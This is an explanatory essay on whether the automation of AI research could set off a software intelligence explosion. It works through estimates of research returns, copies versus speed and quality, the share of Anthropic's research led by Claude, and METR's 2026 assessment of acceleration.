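*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) argues that once AI systems automate AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which means that *r* in the equation could be above 1.

Researchers can estimate *r* from history by counting how many times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of cumulative research. Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months means efficiency doubled 1.5 times a year. If cumulative research doubled every year, *r* was 1.5. If it tripled every year, *r* was 0.95. With research doubling yearly, the ends of their confidence interval, 5 and 14 months, give values of 2.4 and 0.86. The efficiency data alone are therefore consistent with both an explosion and a slowdown.

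Research input is also hard to measure. An estimate can include researchers, their pay or the chips they use for experiments. If budgets for experiments grew faster than staff, including them raises the measured growth of research input and lowers the estimate of *r*.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper Davidson co-wrote in reply to recent sceptics, uses estimates from several kinds of software. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found mistakes in its figures for linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Davidson's co-author agreed that two numbers needed correcting and said he had meant to use a simple calculation because he was suspicious of the more complex statistical model. The two methods give different values of *r* for the same history.

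The same reader questioned the unit, because these estimates measure efficiency while the equation uses labour. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher on the same chips, but this doubles *S* only if twice as many copies do twice as much research. The reader doubted that they would, because accuracy rises only linearly as compute grows exponentially.

Davidson's co-author replied that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of improving the accuracy of one. He imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Every copy would be as good as Ava, whereas a company that hires more people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few Avas would bring a roughly proportional gain, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to have all her blind spots.

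Accuracy on one task is the wrong unit for this equation, since a laboratory has many experiments to run. The objection about blind spots is stronger because it concerns the amount of useful research. If research labour grows as efficiency to the power *γ* (gamma), the exponent in the feedback equation becomes *γ* × *r* instead of *r*. With an *r* of 1.5, an explosion requires *γ* above two-thirds, so doubling the number of copies must raise research output by at least 59%. The co-author expects *γ* to be about 1.

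The need for chips to run experiments could lower the exponent further. If the pace of research were proportional to the square root of labour times chips, and the number of chips stayed fixed, the exponent would halve. An *r* of 1.5 would become 0.75, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Revenue from better AI might also pay for more chips, but the supply can grow only as fast as companies can build factories and power stations.

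Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* combines several of these influences in one model. It estimates the initial speed-up from automation, the value of *r*, the distance to the best possible software and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Davidson's summary of the paper gives about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These probabilities are guesses, but years of progress are a well-chosen unit. "Three years of progress" means whatever the old process would have achieved in three years, so the forecast can be made from a view of where the old trend was heading, without a scale of intelligence.

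### Copies, speed and quality

The equation treats research labour as a single number, but a developer can use a gain in software in several ways. In one possible mix, from Redwood Research's essay on tenfold increases in effective compute, each tenfold increase raises quality by an estimated 1.2 standard deviations and also allows three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed.

Running three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed produces 3.75 times as much work, while putting the entire gain into copies would produce about ten times as much. The mix is better only if the rise in quality makes an hour of research at least 2.7 times as productive. Redwood Research observes that the best research scientist at an AI company achieves much more than the median one, so higher quality may raise productivity that much within the human range. It considers steep diminishing returns to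 quality plausible far beyond that range.

The author guesses that when AI fully automates AI research, a company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher. Together they would do the work of a million people. In his median forecast, effective compute would then increase tenfold six times in the following year. The company could then run 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, which would match the working hours of four billion people. Each copy would also be 7.2 standard deviations better than before.

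| What someone counts | Gain after six tenfold increases |
|---|---|
| Effective compute | 1,000,000 times |
| Hours of research work | 4,000 times |
| Copies | 1,000 times |
| Speed of each copy | 4 times |
| Quality of each copy | 7.2 standard deviations |

Hours of work grow as effective compute to the power 0.6. If we ignored quality, *γ* would be 0.6, and an *r* of 1.5 would give an exponent of 0.9, just too low for an explosion. If the quality gained at each step made an hour of work 2.7 times as productive, *γ* would be 1 and the exponent 1.5. So the forecast depends on how much more research a better researcher gets done, which can't be worked out from standard deviations alone.

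Running an AI system faster doesn't have the same effect as running more copies of it. If an experiment has ten stages and each depends on the one before, a system that thinks ten times as fast can finish the thinking in a tenth of the time, but ten copies may have to wait for one another. More copies help most when there are many separate ideas to test.

### The share of research that Claude leads

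In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Ramez Naam writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic's chart of these estimates shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

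The share has a ceiling, so a forecast depends heavily on the scale. If we take February's value as 1% and extend a straight line, the share reaches 90% in late 2027. If we extend the logarithm of the odds, as an S-curve implies, it reaches 90% in early 2027. We can't tell which curve is right from two readings six months apart. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data. Todd expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

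The effect on the pace of research follows another curve. Suppose all tasks originally took equally long, and the tasks that Claude leads now take no time while people do the rest at their old speed. A share of 26% would then make research 1.35 times as fast, 50% would double its speed and 90% would make it ten times as fast. Returns to automation are explosive in this example, but the remaining human work limits the speedup at every step, however the share is labelled. Thorstad likewise argues that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole gets at most ten times faster.

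Naam considers AI still far from running research alone. In OpenAI's internal data, its models completed without human help 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models had an 80% success rate on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July was similar to the average. Using the rule that five ECI points double the time horizon, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to handle tasks of about four hours on METR's kind of task, 16 times as long as the 15 minutes in OpenAI's data.

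The sixteenfold gap is between different kinds of work, as Naam acknowledges. The lack of change within OpenAI's data is better evidence, because a result that stays the same on one scale also stays the same however that scale is relabelled. But researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length, and a constant success rate could then hide an improvement.

### A steady slope and a steeper one

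Naam estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that threshold corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the equation above, the present exponent is between 0.1 and 0.2. Progress from feedback alone would then slow quickly, with each doubling taking at least 16 times as long as the last, and further progress would depend on more chips and money. He also sees no acceleration in overall progress so far, and Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year since 2024.

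That steady slope is compatible with exponential growth, because time horizons double with about every five points on the index. If research labour also doubles with a fixed number of points, a straight line on the index means that labour is growing exponentially. The steady slope is better evidence against *S* becoming infinite in the near future. For any *r* above 1, the feedback equation makes the slope of log *S* double by halfway between the start and the date when *S* becomes infinite. But people did most of the research behind the models on Epoch's chart, so the steady slope is weak evidence about what will happen when AI does more of it.

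The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion similar to Naam's. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they find AI progress is getting faster but each unit of it takes more research, and that their model suggests ideas are getting harder to find. This doesn't settle whether AI research can feed on itself, because in the feedback equation the research needed for each further point on a logarithmic index rises even when *r* is 2. Garicano and Imas's case depends on their estimate of how much research labour each unit of progress adds.

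Newer evidence points towards acceleration. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. In the findings that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

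METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers. That would explain how research could have sped up by more than the 1.35 times that a 26% share allows in the example above. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that employees in informal polls estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

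Epoch's public index and Anthropic's private one can both be right. Epoch tracks the best released models from all developers, whereas METR's figure covers one company and includes its unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Anthropic's own estimate was 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models.

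A sudden change of speed depends less on the choice of scale than a curve does. The models just before and just after the change are at almost the same level, so any smooth change of scale multiplies both slopes by almost the same factor and barely changes their ratio. However, METR's figure compares averages over long periods, which do depend on the scale. Suppose AECI points convert to time horizons as Epoch's do, and the index rose by 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and 1.9 times as fast over the next year. The average number of hours gained per month would then have risen more than 80-fold. If the index had kept rising at 15 points a year, that average would still have risen more than 11-fold.

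The ratio also can't show whether the acceleration will continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of its four measures. That acceleration came in 2024, long before Claude led a noticeable share of research, and progress then followed a new straight line. If the recent change is another step of this kind, it implies no finite date. If the slope instead climbed smoothly to 1.9 times its old value over the year to October 2026, the feedback equation would give a finite date in late 2027. That calculation assumes AI already does all the research, so the date is not a forecast, but it shows how much two readings of the same ratio can differ.

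METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and is not confident. Infobae reports that METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more kinds of research could speed up progress further. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

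Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

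Two weeks after its assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which drew on publicly available models and concluded that the abilities needed for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. If models become too capable for the available tests, an index built from those tests can flatten even while research speeds up. Researchers could avoid this by giving older and newer models the same research problems and chips, and timing how long each takes to reach a fixed improvement.
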